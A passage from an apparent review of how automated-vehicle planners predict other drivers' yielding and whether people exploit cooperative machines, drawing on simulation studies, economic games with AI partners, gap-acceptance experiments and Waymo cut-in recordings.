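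Neither set of results directly measures reliance on courtesy. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its high score among IDM cars cannot have come from cutting in. Hagedorn and colleagues' breakdown of the scores comes closer. Among SMART drivers rather than IDM cars, learned planners lost most on time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, which all depend on what other drivers do. They lost much less on keeping to the road and the speed limit. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this pattern to IDM cars leaving large gaps and yielding early. Yet in lane changes and some other highly interactive situations, scores fell less or rose, because SMART drivers respond to a car in the next lane.

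In very dense lane-change scenarios, the score of CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning among IDM cars, fell from 66 with IDM traffic to 29 with SMART traffic. In one run it changed lanes suddenly inside a junction and collided with another car. A policy that had learned to rely on others braking would be expected to do worse in this way, but CaRL's score rose in light and medium traffic, and there were only ten scenarios at each density. PlanCNN, which learned by imitating people rather than by driving among IDM cars, fell from 61 to 0 in the same very dense traffic. Some of these merges were nearly impossible, so learned reliance on IDM drivers cannot explain all of the drop in scores.

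Learned drivers also have flaws. In Hagedorn's tests, SMART always chose the most probable next movement, so a simulated driver with a 73% chance of easing off in the next half-second would ease off every time. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) also found large differences between learned traffic models. Nexus, the design on which nuPlan-R's drivers are based, scored 27.19 on their collision measure, where lower is better, against 8.14 for their own model. Replacing IDM cars with learned ones therefore removes a known bias but doesn't guarantee that the new drivers yield as often as people do.

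### Yielding by choice and yielding under pressure

Even a perfect record of human driving can mislead a planner about what will happen when it pushes in. Suppose a driver merging from a ramp meets 200 drivers in the lane. Half are willing to make room and always yield, while the other half are in a hurry and yield 40% of the time. The merging driver watches how each one approaches and usually goes only when that driver seems likely to yield.

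| Driver in the lane | Encounters | Ramp driver goes | Lane driver yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| In a hurry | 100 | 10 | 4 |

In this record, 94 of the 100 drivers yielded when the ramp driver went. An AV that went every time would also meet the 90 hurried drivers whom the ramp driver let pass, and only 140 of the 200 drivers, or 70%, would yield. Statisticians write the 94% as P(yield | go), the probability that a driver yields given that we see somebody go. They write the 70% as P(yield | do(go)), the probability that a driver yields if we make somebody go regardless.

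With the payoffs used earlier, a planner that relies on the 94% figure expects 1.62 from going and 0.06 from yielding, so it goes. At the true figure of 70%, going is worth −3.9 and yielding 0.3, so the planner makes the wrong choice even though every entry in its data is correct.

In this example, a planner could avoid most of the error by detecting the same signs the ramp driver noticed. Bouton estimates each driver's cooperation for this purpose. Plans that last several seconds are harder because a human ramp driver keeps watching after starting to move and can drop back if the lane driver speeds up. When that happens, the recording contains no merge, so completed merges are mostly cases in which somebody made room.

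*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" and answers it with conditional prediction, which forecasts one road user's movements given another's whole future path. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022; Chen Tang, not the Tang of the self-play study) object that this answers a different question, because the recorded path of the car that stands in for the AV is partly a reaction to the other driver and so carries information about what that driver did. A conditional model in effect assumes that the driver knows the AV's plan in advance. An interventional model predicts what the driver will do if the AV carries out its plan regardless of the driver's response, and the driver sees each movement only as it happens.

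Tang and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a simulation of two cars approaching the same point from 15 metres away. The human-driven car was moving at 8 metres per second and the AV at 5, but the AV then accelerated hard. Under the conditional forecast, the human-driven car would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers ran the AV's plan 10,000 times, the human-driven car often braked later than forecast and sometimes did not yield, and some runs ended in collisions. The simulated human followed a version of the IDM with random variation, so the experiment shows an error in reasoning but doesn't measure how often real drivers refuse to yield.

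They then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a published prediction model, using recorded traffic. They divided a six-second plan into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of the other road user's first two seconds. On one measure of accuracy, the last two parts supplied nearly 40% of the improvement, though they should have contributed nothing, because nobody can react to a movement that has not happened yet. When the researchers blocked the path from those parts to the forecast, the contribution fell to almost zero. The blocked model had about the same average position error but did worse on a score that rewards giving high probability to what actually happened, so a team that chose its model by that score would choose the flawed one.

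Sadigh's nested planner has a similar weakness by design, because its predicted driver knows the AV's next few moves in advance. Other planners overestimate their influence in a simpler way. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) compares a driver's behaviour with a forecast that leaves out the AV, then attributes the whole difference to the AV. The paper acknowledges that the driver may instead be braking for a car three places ahead, but describes the simplification as useful.

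An interventional model can remove the advance knowledge, but it can't fill gaps in the recordings. If few human drivers forced their way in front of someone in a hurry, the data contain little about how such people respond. Learned traffic models such as SMART have this problem too, although their drivers react step by step. A planner that compares many plans will tend to favour those for which the prediction model overstates how readily people yield. Tang and colleagues suggest a check that detects plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner cannot exploit the model's errors.

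### Testing the model of the driver

*Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) criticises planners that use inverse reinforcement learning to predict how drivers react. It argues that these planners assume full control over other vehicles, and that overconfidence in the model can make the AV aggressive and dangerous. "Full control" is an overstatement, but a planner that chooses its actions for the reactions they are predicted to cause does come close to controlling other drivers when its model is right. Relying on those reactions is risky because the model may be wrong.

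Hu and colleagues instead trained simulated cars together, gave each a different level of cooperativeness and penalised any car that made another brake hard. The trained policy succeeded in all 100 test scenarios, and in 95 of them no car incurred a penalty. A car that followed the IDM succeeded in 80, and only 12 were free of penalties. But the surrounding cars ran the same trained policy, so, as with self-play, the result is weak evidence of how the policy would perform among people.

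Researchers usually test a driver model by measuring the average distance between its predicted positions and recorded ones over eight seconds. Hagedorn and colleagues report an error of 9.6 metres for the IDM and 0.75 metres for SMART. A small error suggests that a model predicts ordinary traffic well, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict how a driver responds when an AV forces its way in.

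Siebinga and colleagues compared a model with human drivers in more detail. Nine pairs of people drove towards a merge point in linked simulators, where they could speed up and slow down but not steer. Neither driver had right of way, and they would have crashed in every trial if both had held their speed. The researchers then simulated the same 990 trials with a model in which each driver forms a belief about what the other will do and changes plan when the risk passes a personal threshold.

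The model reproduced which driver tended to act and by how much. People differed considerably. In one pair, the driver on the left usually slowed down, while the driver on the right hardly reacted. Collisions ended 28 of the human trials and 29 of the simulated ones. The model also made mistakes that matter to a planner. Simulated drivers sometimes both braked until one stopped, which never happened with people, and differences in speed between the two cars had opposite effects on simulated and human drivers.

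This is better evidence than most driver models have, but Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same 18 drivers whose behaviour they then compared with the model. The match shows that the model can describe those drivers, but doesn't show that it can predict how others will behave. An AV on a ramp meets unfamiliar drivers and has a few seconds to learn which kind of driver it is facing.

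### Lowering confidence when a driver does something unexpected

One way to live with an imperfect model is to rely on it less when it fails. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, built a planner called BIBeR that does this for each nearby driver. It starts with an ordinary forecast of several paths the driver might take, made without considering how the AV could influence them. Over ten rounds, it then gives more weight to paths that would suit the driver given what everyone else is likely to do, and chooses the AV's own path in the same way. In each round, the weight *w* of a path with reward *R* becomes

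new *w* = *w* × exp(*cR*)

Here *c* is the planner's confidence in its interactive forecast for that driver. It is the probability, updated by Bayes' rule, that this forecast explains the driver's recent movements better than the ordinary forecast, which does not assume the driver will respond to the planner. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the driver then holds speed, although the interactive forecast predicted slowing. If holding speed is three times as likely under the ordinary forecast as under the interactive one, *c* falls to 0.25. A path worth 2 points more than another then gains on it by a factor of 1.6 in each round, down from 2.7, so the planner stays closer to the ordinary forecast.

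In simulated traffic with SMART drivers, the confidence estimate improved time to collision, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other measures. A comparison with SPDM, which provides BIBeR's candidate plans but assumes that other cars hold their speed, suggests that predicting people's responses helps in lane changes, where the AV needs somebody to make room, and is slightly harmful in more ordinary driving. BIBeR scored 70.0 against SPDM's 63.4 in lane-change scenarios, but 86.5 against 89.5 on a random sample of driving situations.

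The method also has limits that its scores don't show. Confidence falls only after a driver has done something unexpected, which may be too late if the AV is already halfway into the lane. *c* compares only two forecasts, so it can stay high when both are poor, as long as the interactive one is slightly better.

### Has the error caused conflicts with real drivers?

Hagedorn, Peng, Hu and Distelzweig tested planners in simulation, Tang and colleagues used a simulation and recorded traffic, and the people in Siebinga's experiment drove against each other. These studies show that mistaken predictions of yielding occur and can lead to simulated crashes. None shows such a mistake causing a conflict between an AV and a real driver, and they don't establish how often these mistakes endanger anyone on the road.

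Tang and colleagues explain that the effect would be hard to detect because it would appear only in highly interactive situations, which make up a small part of driving. Even road tests could easily miss it. A low crash rate over many kilometres would not rule it out either, because a driver who did not intend to yield can still brake at the last moment. The AV's records would then show a successful merge, and a planner that learned from them would treat it as another case of a driver giving way.

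## Do people take more from a cooperative machine than from a cooperative person?

Traffic recordings cannot show why a driver takes a short gap in front of an AV, but economic games can help separate the possible motives. In these games, two players each choose whether to cooperate or look after themselves, and their choices determine how much money each receives. Researchers can ask players what they expect their partner to do, and can replace a human partner with a machine while keeping everything else the same.

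In a 2021 study, Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments of this kind with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human ones, but cooperated less with the AI when they could gain by not cooperating. The researchers call this greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person "algorithm exploitation". Many participants also took advantage of humans in the same game, so the term applies only to the difference in how they treated the two.

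### How the experiments worked

Each person played one game, once, for 50 cents and a bonus of up to $2. In the first eight experiments, a point was worth two cents. Participants always knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first four experiments, the researchers described the AI as software that makes its own choices and said it was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. In practice, the program cooperated as often as human participants had in the same game.

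In the Trust game, the first player can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, which means refusing to cooperate. Each gets 70 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does.

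The Stag Hunt rewards cooperation more strongly. Two cooperators get 100 each, a defector gets 50 regardless, and someone who cooperates alone gets nothing.

| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
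| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

### Exploitation or distrust?

Before the experiments, Karpus and colleagues thought people might expect machines to be selfish and so cooperate with them less. In that case, participants should have expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human. None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, but second players in the Trust game were less than half as likely to cooperate with the AI as with a human.

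Those second players provide the clearest evidence, because they chose after learning that their partner had cooperated. Distrust therefore cannot explain why two-thirds of them took the 100 points from the AI. Doing so earned them an extra 60 cents and cost the AI $1.40.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret, because a player may defect out of greed or to avoid being let down. Karpus and colleagues therefore looked separately at participants who expected the other player to cooperate. Of these, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI.

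The Stag Hunt tests another possible explanation, that people simply enjoy beating a machine. A player who defects against a cooperative partner wins by 50 points to 0 but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Few people did this, and the difference between human and AI partners was not significant. First players in the Trust game, who also needed cooperation to earn more, were just as willing to take a chance on the AI as on a human. People seem to have cooperated less with AI mainly when defecting earned them more.

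The ninth experiment, with 326 participants, used a new game called Reciprocity. The first player decides whether to continue, and then the second player decides. The second player takes a risk by continuing and cannot earn more than by stopping. If both continue, the first player either splits $2 equally or keeps it all. Among first players who reached this last choice, 43% shared with a human and 22% shared with the AI.

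### The game closest to traffic

Of the games in the study, Chicken is the closest to a merge. Karpus and colleagues used these payoffs, with the participant's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Participant defects** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Among 204 participants, 69% cooperated with a human and 56% with the AI. Expectations were again close, with 67% expecting a human to cooperate and 70% expecting the AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 73% cooperated with a human and 57% with the AI.

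In Chicken, a player who expects the partner to cooperate does better by defecting, so participants could have cooperated less with the AI because they trusted it more. But their expectations of AI and human partners did not differ significantly, nor did their confidence in those expectations, so the researchers attribute the lower cooperation to a greater readiness to exploit the AI.

The evidence is weaker than in the Trust game. A one-tailed test, which looked only for lower cooperation with AI, gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap runs from roughly zero to 26 points.

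A 2020 replication did not strengthen the result. Another 422 people played Trust and 214 played Chicken against an AI with a different description. Half learned that its earnings would go to the institution it represented, and the others learned nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the AI in Trust, but in Chicken they cooperated more than before. The researchers attributed this to a mix of less exploitation, more caution and a greater general willingness to cooperate, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic. All the new Chicken players faced an AI, so the researchers had no new group with human partners to help separate these causes.

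The payoffs also make defecting much safer than pushing into traffic. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, defecting earns 100*q* on average and cooperating earns 20 + 50*q*. Defecting is better once *q* is above 40%, whereas pushing in at the merge described earlier was better only if the other party yielded more than 87.5% of the time. The AI in this experiment cooperated 69% of the time, so defecting earned about 29 cents more on average, and the same was true against a human. Players who both defected lost their bonuses, whereas drivers who both refuse to yield may be injured.

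### Is it the same in Japan?

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games for the earlier study. The Japanese participants read a translation of the same instructions and earned similar amounts in yen.

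| Share who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Among second players in the Trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan, a statistically significant difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the comparison between countries was too imprecise to show whether exploitation was weaker in Japan.

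Algorithm exploitation was weaker in Japan, at least in the Trust game, but it may still exist there. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues write in their abstract that it is "absent in Japan", which is a stronger conclusion than their data support. When they combined the second players in the Trust game with the people who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 69% of the Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. The difference was not significant, but by their calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real.

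The comparison cannot show that Japanese culture is the reason. The researchers use "culture" to mean country of residence, and acknowledge that language, economics or politics could explain the difference. The American data also come from early 2019 and the Japanese data from summer 2021, after the start of the pandemic, which the researchers had already suspected of changing how people played. Comparing human and AI partners within each country controls for any general rise in cooperation, but not for a change in how people regard machines. A new American sample in 2021 would have helped.

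### Guilt as an explanation

Participants rated their feelings about the result from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner averaged 1.5 for guilt when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. Americans also felt less guilty about keeping the money in the Reciprocity game when their partner was an AI.

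This fits the idea that people hold back from exploiting others partly because they would feel bad about it, and that Americans feel less bad when the victim is a machine. "Cutting off a robot in traffic doesn't hurt its feelings," Karpus says in *Philosophy* (2025), an LMU Munich press release about the study.

The ratings don't prove that guilt changes behaviour. Participants gave them after seeing the outcome, and the comparison covers only people who had exploited their partner, so it leaves out anyone whom guilt had stopped. This probably matters most for Americans with human partners, since only a quarter of second players in the Trust game exploited a human, and they may have been unusually untroubled by it. The true difference between guilt over exploiting a human and guilt over exploiting an AI could therefore be larger than the difference in ratings. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues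 call the link between guilt and behaviour correlational. They suggest that Japanese participants may have been more inclined to attribute feelings to machines, to worry about their reputation, or to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's earnings.

### When a person bears the machine's loss

In most of these experiments, nobody received the AI's points, whereas a driver who cuts in front of an AV usually delays somebody. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested a situation closer to the one on the road. In their online study of 3,552 people, ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for a participant, who kept the resulting payoff. In most versions of the experiment, the other player knew when ChatGPT was deciding.

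People still treated the AI worse. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 56% with a human decision-maker to 49% with ChatGPT. In the Trust game, second players returned about 8% less when ChatGPT, rather than a person, had decided to trust them. That drop was far smaller than among the Americans in the earlier Trust game, perhaps because a real person would bear the loss. But the games differed, and participants in the ChatGPT study made separate decisions for a human and an AI partner, which may have encouraged them to treat the two alike.

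Distrust played a larger part here. Among first players, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a human, and people expected ChatGPT to be less kind. They also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the other person's decision. Distrust and this weaker concern for equality probably both contributed.

The Stag Hunt results also suggest that the earlier experiments may not have fully ruled out distrust. Cooperation fell from 76% with humans to 70% with ChatGPT, a highly significant difference. Karpus and colleagues had found a similar drop, from 86% to 80%, but with only 205 participants they could not distinguish it from chance. Selfishness is a poor explanation for the drop, since anyone who expects their partner to cooperate in a Stag Hunt earns more by cooperating too.

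### Experiments that found little or no gap

People may cooperate with humans and machines at similar rates but defect for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated 50.7% of the time with partners labelled human and 47.8% with those labelled AI, a difference that was not significant. But in 41% of defections against AI, the player had expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 30% against humans. This kind of defection, which can be called exploitation, made up about 21% of all choices with AI partners and 15% with human ones. Defection by people who expected their partner to defect was slightly less common with AI. A weakness of this measure is that if people simply expect more cooperation from AI, more of their defections will be counted as exploitation.

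Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found no detectable difference. Groups of three people and one program played ten rounds of a game in which each member could put up to 100 tokens into a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally. Among the 236 participants, describing the program as an AI rather than a fourth person changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. But participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the program had contributed, and anyone who held back also cost two other people money. A driver, by contrast, can see which car has braked and take advantage of that car alone.

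Several experiments let people talk to an AI before choosing. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Some faced AI agents built on the language model GPT-4, which the researchers instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Fair agents were told to balance their own interests against the common good, with a slight preference for their own.

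Among students who knew what their partners were, those facing fair agents cooperated about as much as those facing humans. Students facing cooperative agents cooperated significantly less, even though these agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises. The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. The students met a different agent each round, but every agent they met had the same instructions. A driver who meets many AVs running the same software is in a similar position and could learn that they will all brake.

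This is the most direct laboratory evidence that unconditional cooperation encourages people to take more. It does not show that agents gain cooperation by breaking promises, because the agents also differed in how they reasoned and what they said. Wang, Song and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. The students in their study still broke more promises to the fair agents than to other people.

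In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory, some against the language model GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. People cooperated with the AI 49% of the time without conversation and 84% of the time when they could chat once beforehand. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025) also found more cooperation when people could communicate with the AI.

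Anwar and Georgalos had no group that played against humans without conversation, so their study cannot show whether there was a gap before anyone could talk. Their AI usually opened by cooperating, but if a person defected it retaliated for longer than people did, so exploiting it could cost a player money in later rounds. A driver who cuts in on an AV has no conversation with it first and is usually gone before it can respond.

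### How much carries over to the road

The games remove most of what makes driving dangerous, and the stakes are a dollar or two. The samples are mostly online workers and students. In the first experiments by Karpus and colleagues, more people failed the comprehension test or dropped out than finished, so those who finished may not represent even the people who use the recruitment websites. These limits don't make the Trust result likely to be a fluke, but they leave the size of any effect in traffic unknown.

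Because participants played only once, the experiments also leave out what drivers learn. The AI in the American and Japanese experiments cooperated as often as people did, but a driver may come to believe that an AV will always brake. As in the merge game, that driver has a reason to go first even if cutting off a machine feels as bad as cutting off a person. Drivers could therefore treat AVs worse without algorithm exploitation in the laboratory sense, which requires people to treat machines differently from humans when they expect the same behaviour from both.

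Another difference is that the online players were anonymous to everyone, while drivers on the road can face social pressure. Karpus and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot give anyone an angry look, which may weaken one restraint on drivers. But passengers and the people in the cars behind can still give them one.

Karpus nevertheless suggests in the press release that driverless taxis could catch on in Tokyo well before they are common in Berlin, London or New York, provided that the Japanese show robots as much respect as they show each other. This is a conjecture, because the experiments involved no vehicles and the 2025 comparison included nobody from Germany or Britain. In the paper, the forecast is conditional on the laboratory results holding on real roads. Even if they do, the spread of taxis also depends on regulation, cost and where companies choose to operate,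 so an early success in Tokyo or New York would not show that courtesy towards machines was the reason.

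## Do drivers accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars?

If people on the road are more willing to take advantage of machines than of other people, as some participants were in the laboratory games, they should accept smaller gaps in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. But they might do so only because they think an AV brakes more reliably. Several experiments have therefore made both kinds of car drive identically and changed only what people believed about them.

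### Turning under time pressure

In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) had 17 people stop at junctions in a driving simulator. Cars passed at 50 km/h, too close together for anyone to enter except at one wider gap, and taking that gap forced the next car to brake. That car was an AV at half the junctions and had a human driver at the other half. The researchers told participants that the AVs were programmed to drive defensively and avoid collisions.

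Each person drove one block of ten junctions without a time limit, and one with a limit and a cash reward for meeting it.

| Share of gaps accepted | In front of a human driver | In front of an AV |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Time limit | 69.4% | 89.0% |

With a time limit, people took the gap in front of the AV much more often (p = 0.002). Without one, they took it slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The p-value assumes that the 168 timed decisions are independent, but 17 people made about ten each, so a few people with consistent habits could account for much of the result.

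The follow-up study, *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022), kept the time pressure but did not find the effect again. Its 12 participants each turned left across oncoming traffic at 100 junctions and earned €1 for every ten they finished in time. They were again told that AVs drove defensively, and also that AVs braked faster than people. The gaps ranged from 1 to 6 seconds, and the estimated gap that participants accepted half the time was 3.09 seconds in front of AVs and 3.08 seconds in front of human drivers. Yet seven of the 12 said they preferred to turn in front of AVs.

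The experiments' designs may explain their different results. In the first experiment, anyone who refused the one usable gap had to wait for all the traffic to pass. In the second, a better gap usually followed, so people had less reason to force a car to brake.

Unni and colleagues also recorded brain activity with light sensors on the scalp. A statistical model used four seconds of readings to classify which kind of car a person was turning in front of. It was right 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The AVs were yellow, had no visible driver and made up 15% of the traffic, so the readings may reflect how the cars looked rather than a different attitude to risk.

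### One car, with and without a sticker

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) studied gap acceptance on a real road, a quiet 3-kilometre stretch near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen men drove their own cars and met a Toyota Prius that always had the same professional driver. In some runs, the Prius had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel. In others, it had neither, and the driver's hands were visible at the top of the wheel.

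Participants waited in a parking area beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each lowered a hand at the last moment when pulling out in front of it still seemed safe. Their critical gap was the time the Prius then needed to reach them. Critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius looked automated (p = 0.001).

Partway through, participants read a short text about the AV. About half read that the AV avoided risks and could fully detect its surroundings. The rest read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, which could lead to unsafe situations.

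| Text | Mean critical gap before reading | Mean critical gap after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8.82 s | 7.59 s |
| Negative | 6.72 s | 6.54 s |

The drop after the positive text was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the negative text had no detectable effect. Participants said they felt safe because someone in the Prius could take over. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the two groups had only nine and eight men and already differed by two seconds before reading the texts.

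Practice may also explain part of the results. The data contain 69 critical gaps for the human-driven Prius, but three runs per participant would give at most 54, so the data appear to include the first trial run, in which the Prius always looked human-driven. The runs after the texts were also each man's last with the AV. If people signal smaller gaps as they get used to the task, both comparisons would overstate how much of the change was due to the AV.

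The men also never pulled out and had nothing to gain from a smaller gap, so they may have been signalling what felt comfortable rather than the smallest gap they would have taken.

In the rest of each run, participants actually drove, following the Prius for about a kilometre and then overtaking it. When the Prius looked automated, half of them followed it more closely and half less closely, with no significant difference overall. Their average headway when they moved back in front of it was 1.7 seconds before they had read any text and 1.3 seconds after they had read the positive one, a significant drop.

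Soni and colleagues point out that the changes appeared only when the AV was behind the participant, or would have been, and so had to keep the distance. This is consistent with people relying on the AV to make room. However, the equipment could have missed a small change in following distance, because its satellite positions were accurate only to about 4 metres, which is about the distance a car travels in a quarter of a second at 60 km/h.

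### When appearance makes no difference

An earlier, larger experiment found little evidence that drivers accept smaller gaps in front of AVs. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes a pilot study for GATEway, a British project on automated transport in Greenwich. Sixty people in a simulator crossed a stream of 20 cars in which the gaps gradually grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. AVs made up 20% of the stream in some drives and 80% in others, and their roof sensors were either conspicuous or discreet. Participants had read that AVs avoid risk and obey traffic laws.

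Participants did not seek out AVs. When 20% of the cars were AVs, 18% of those who crossed between cars pulled out in front of one, and when 80% were AVs, 82% did. They accepted no smaller gaps in front of AVs than in front of other cars, and the conspicuous sensor made no difference. The average gap was slightly smaller when most of the traffic was automated, at 4.42 seconds against 4.62 (p = 0.04). This is hard to interpret, because drivers who relied on AVs should have accepted smaller gaps directly in front of them, and one such result among many tests could easily be chance. TRL also warns that the study may have missed a small effect, because participants chose which car to pull out in front of.

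In a second task, participants could overtake a slow car by pulling out in front of another car coming up in the next lane. They did so in 15% of drives when the car in the next lane was an AV and in 7.5% when it had a human driver. Only 45 of the 360 drives included this manoeuvre, and four people accounted for nearly half of those, so TRL did not test the difference statistically.

Participants' comments afterwards help explain the weak results. One woman had looked for AVs at the junction because she thought she could use a smaller gap in front of them. But most people had judged only the gap and the speed of traffic, and some had noticed what kind of car was coming too late for it to affect their decision. A few said they would pull out in front of an AV if they were in a hurry, but the study did not put participants under time pressure. Trende and colleagues found a difference only when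 there was a time limit.

Participants in most of these experiments knew about AVs mainly from a briefing. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, used simulator data from 95 people who first drove among AVs on a motorway and a regional road. The researchers showed them what the AVs looked like but did not say how they drove. One group encountered cautious AVs that kept 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and another encountered AVs that kept 1.5 seconds. Participants then had to enter a main road where the gaps followed the same pattern whether the next car was an AV or driven by a human.

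When the AVs drove cautiously, the best model of people's choices used only the size of the gap. When the AVs drove less cautiously, people seemed more willing to go in front of human drivers than in front of AVs, though the result was significant only at a looser threshold than usual. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, also report that recognisable, aggressive AVs led people to accept larger gaps.

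The equations suggest something more complicated than greater caution. In both this experiment and that of Unni and colleagues, the chance of accepting a gap rises more steeply with its size when the next car is an AV. The published equations give these probabilities, with the figures from Reddy and colleagues applying to the model's reference driver among the less cautious AVs:

| Gap | In front of a human driver | In front of an AV |
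|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s, Unni and colleagues | 31% | under 1% |
| 3.5 s, Unni and colleagues | 64% | 98% |
| 5 s, Reddy and colleagues | 13% | 7% |
| 8 s, Reddy and colleagues | 37% | 48% |

In these figures, people are more consistent both in refusing short gaps in front of AVs and in accepting longer ones. Unni and colleagues suggest that this is because people feel surer of what an AV will do. That is plausible, but their data include few gaps between 3 and 6 seconds, and the steeper slope that Reddy and colleagues estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

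Because the results are mixed, it is also unclear how much companies would gain by hiding that a car is automated. Hiding it can help only if people treat recognisable AVs differently.

### Cut-ins on public roads

Traffic recordings avoid artificial tasks, but researchers can't control how the cars drive. Alhuraish and colleagues searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for cut-ins in front of the AV or another nearby car.

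| | In front of the AV | In front of another car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The comparison at similar speeds includes only cut-ins in front of cars moving at 40 to 65 km/h. A car at 50 km/h covers the remaining difference of 1.74 metres in about an eighth of a second. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily. If we picked one cut-in at random from each full group, the gap in front of the AV would be shorter about 57% of the time.

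Very short gaps were rarer in front of the AV than in front of other cars, whereas they should have been more common if drivers were pushing in because they expected the AV to brake for anything. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's braking may prevent the shortest gaps, which could happen if it slows when a car starts to drift across. Measurement error could also explain the difference. The recordings give the AV's own position precisely, but its sensors have to estimate the positions of other cars up to 75 metres away. Random errors in those estimates would make more of the gaps between other cars appear very short or very long.

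The speeds do not suggest that drivers were forcing the AV to brake either. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the AV, the gap was not closing when the other car entered. The entering car was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the AV, compared with 3.8 km/h in the other group. Alhuraish and colleagues treat this larger difference as a higher closing speed and as support for exploitation. But a faster car in front is pulling away. At a difference of 6.9 km/h, it would be nearly 4 metres further ahead after two seconds. (One sentence in the paper has the AV moving at least as fast as the entering car, but that conflicts with the paper's definition of the speed difference and with its other figures.)

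The AV's own driving may also have produced the shorter gaps. AVs tend to leave more room ahead than people do, so a driver who has just passed one can move over soon after clearing its front bumper and still have open road to accelerate into. A driver passing someone who follows closely has to fit between two cars and may wait for more room behind. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot easily separate this effect from drivers' intentions. The totals also don't show whether AVs attract more cut-ins, because each recording contains one AV and often many other cars to cut in front of.

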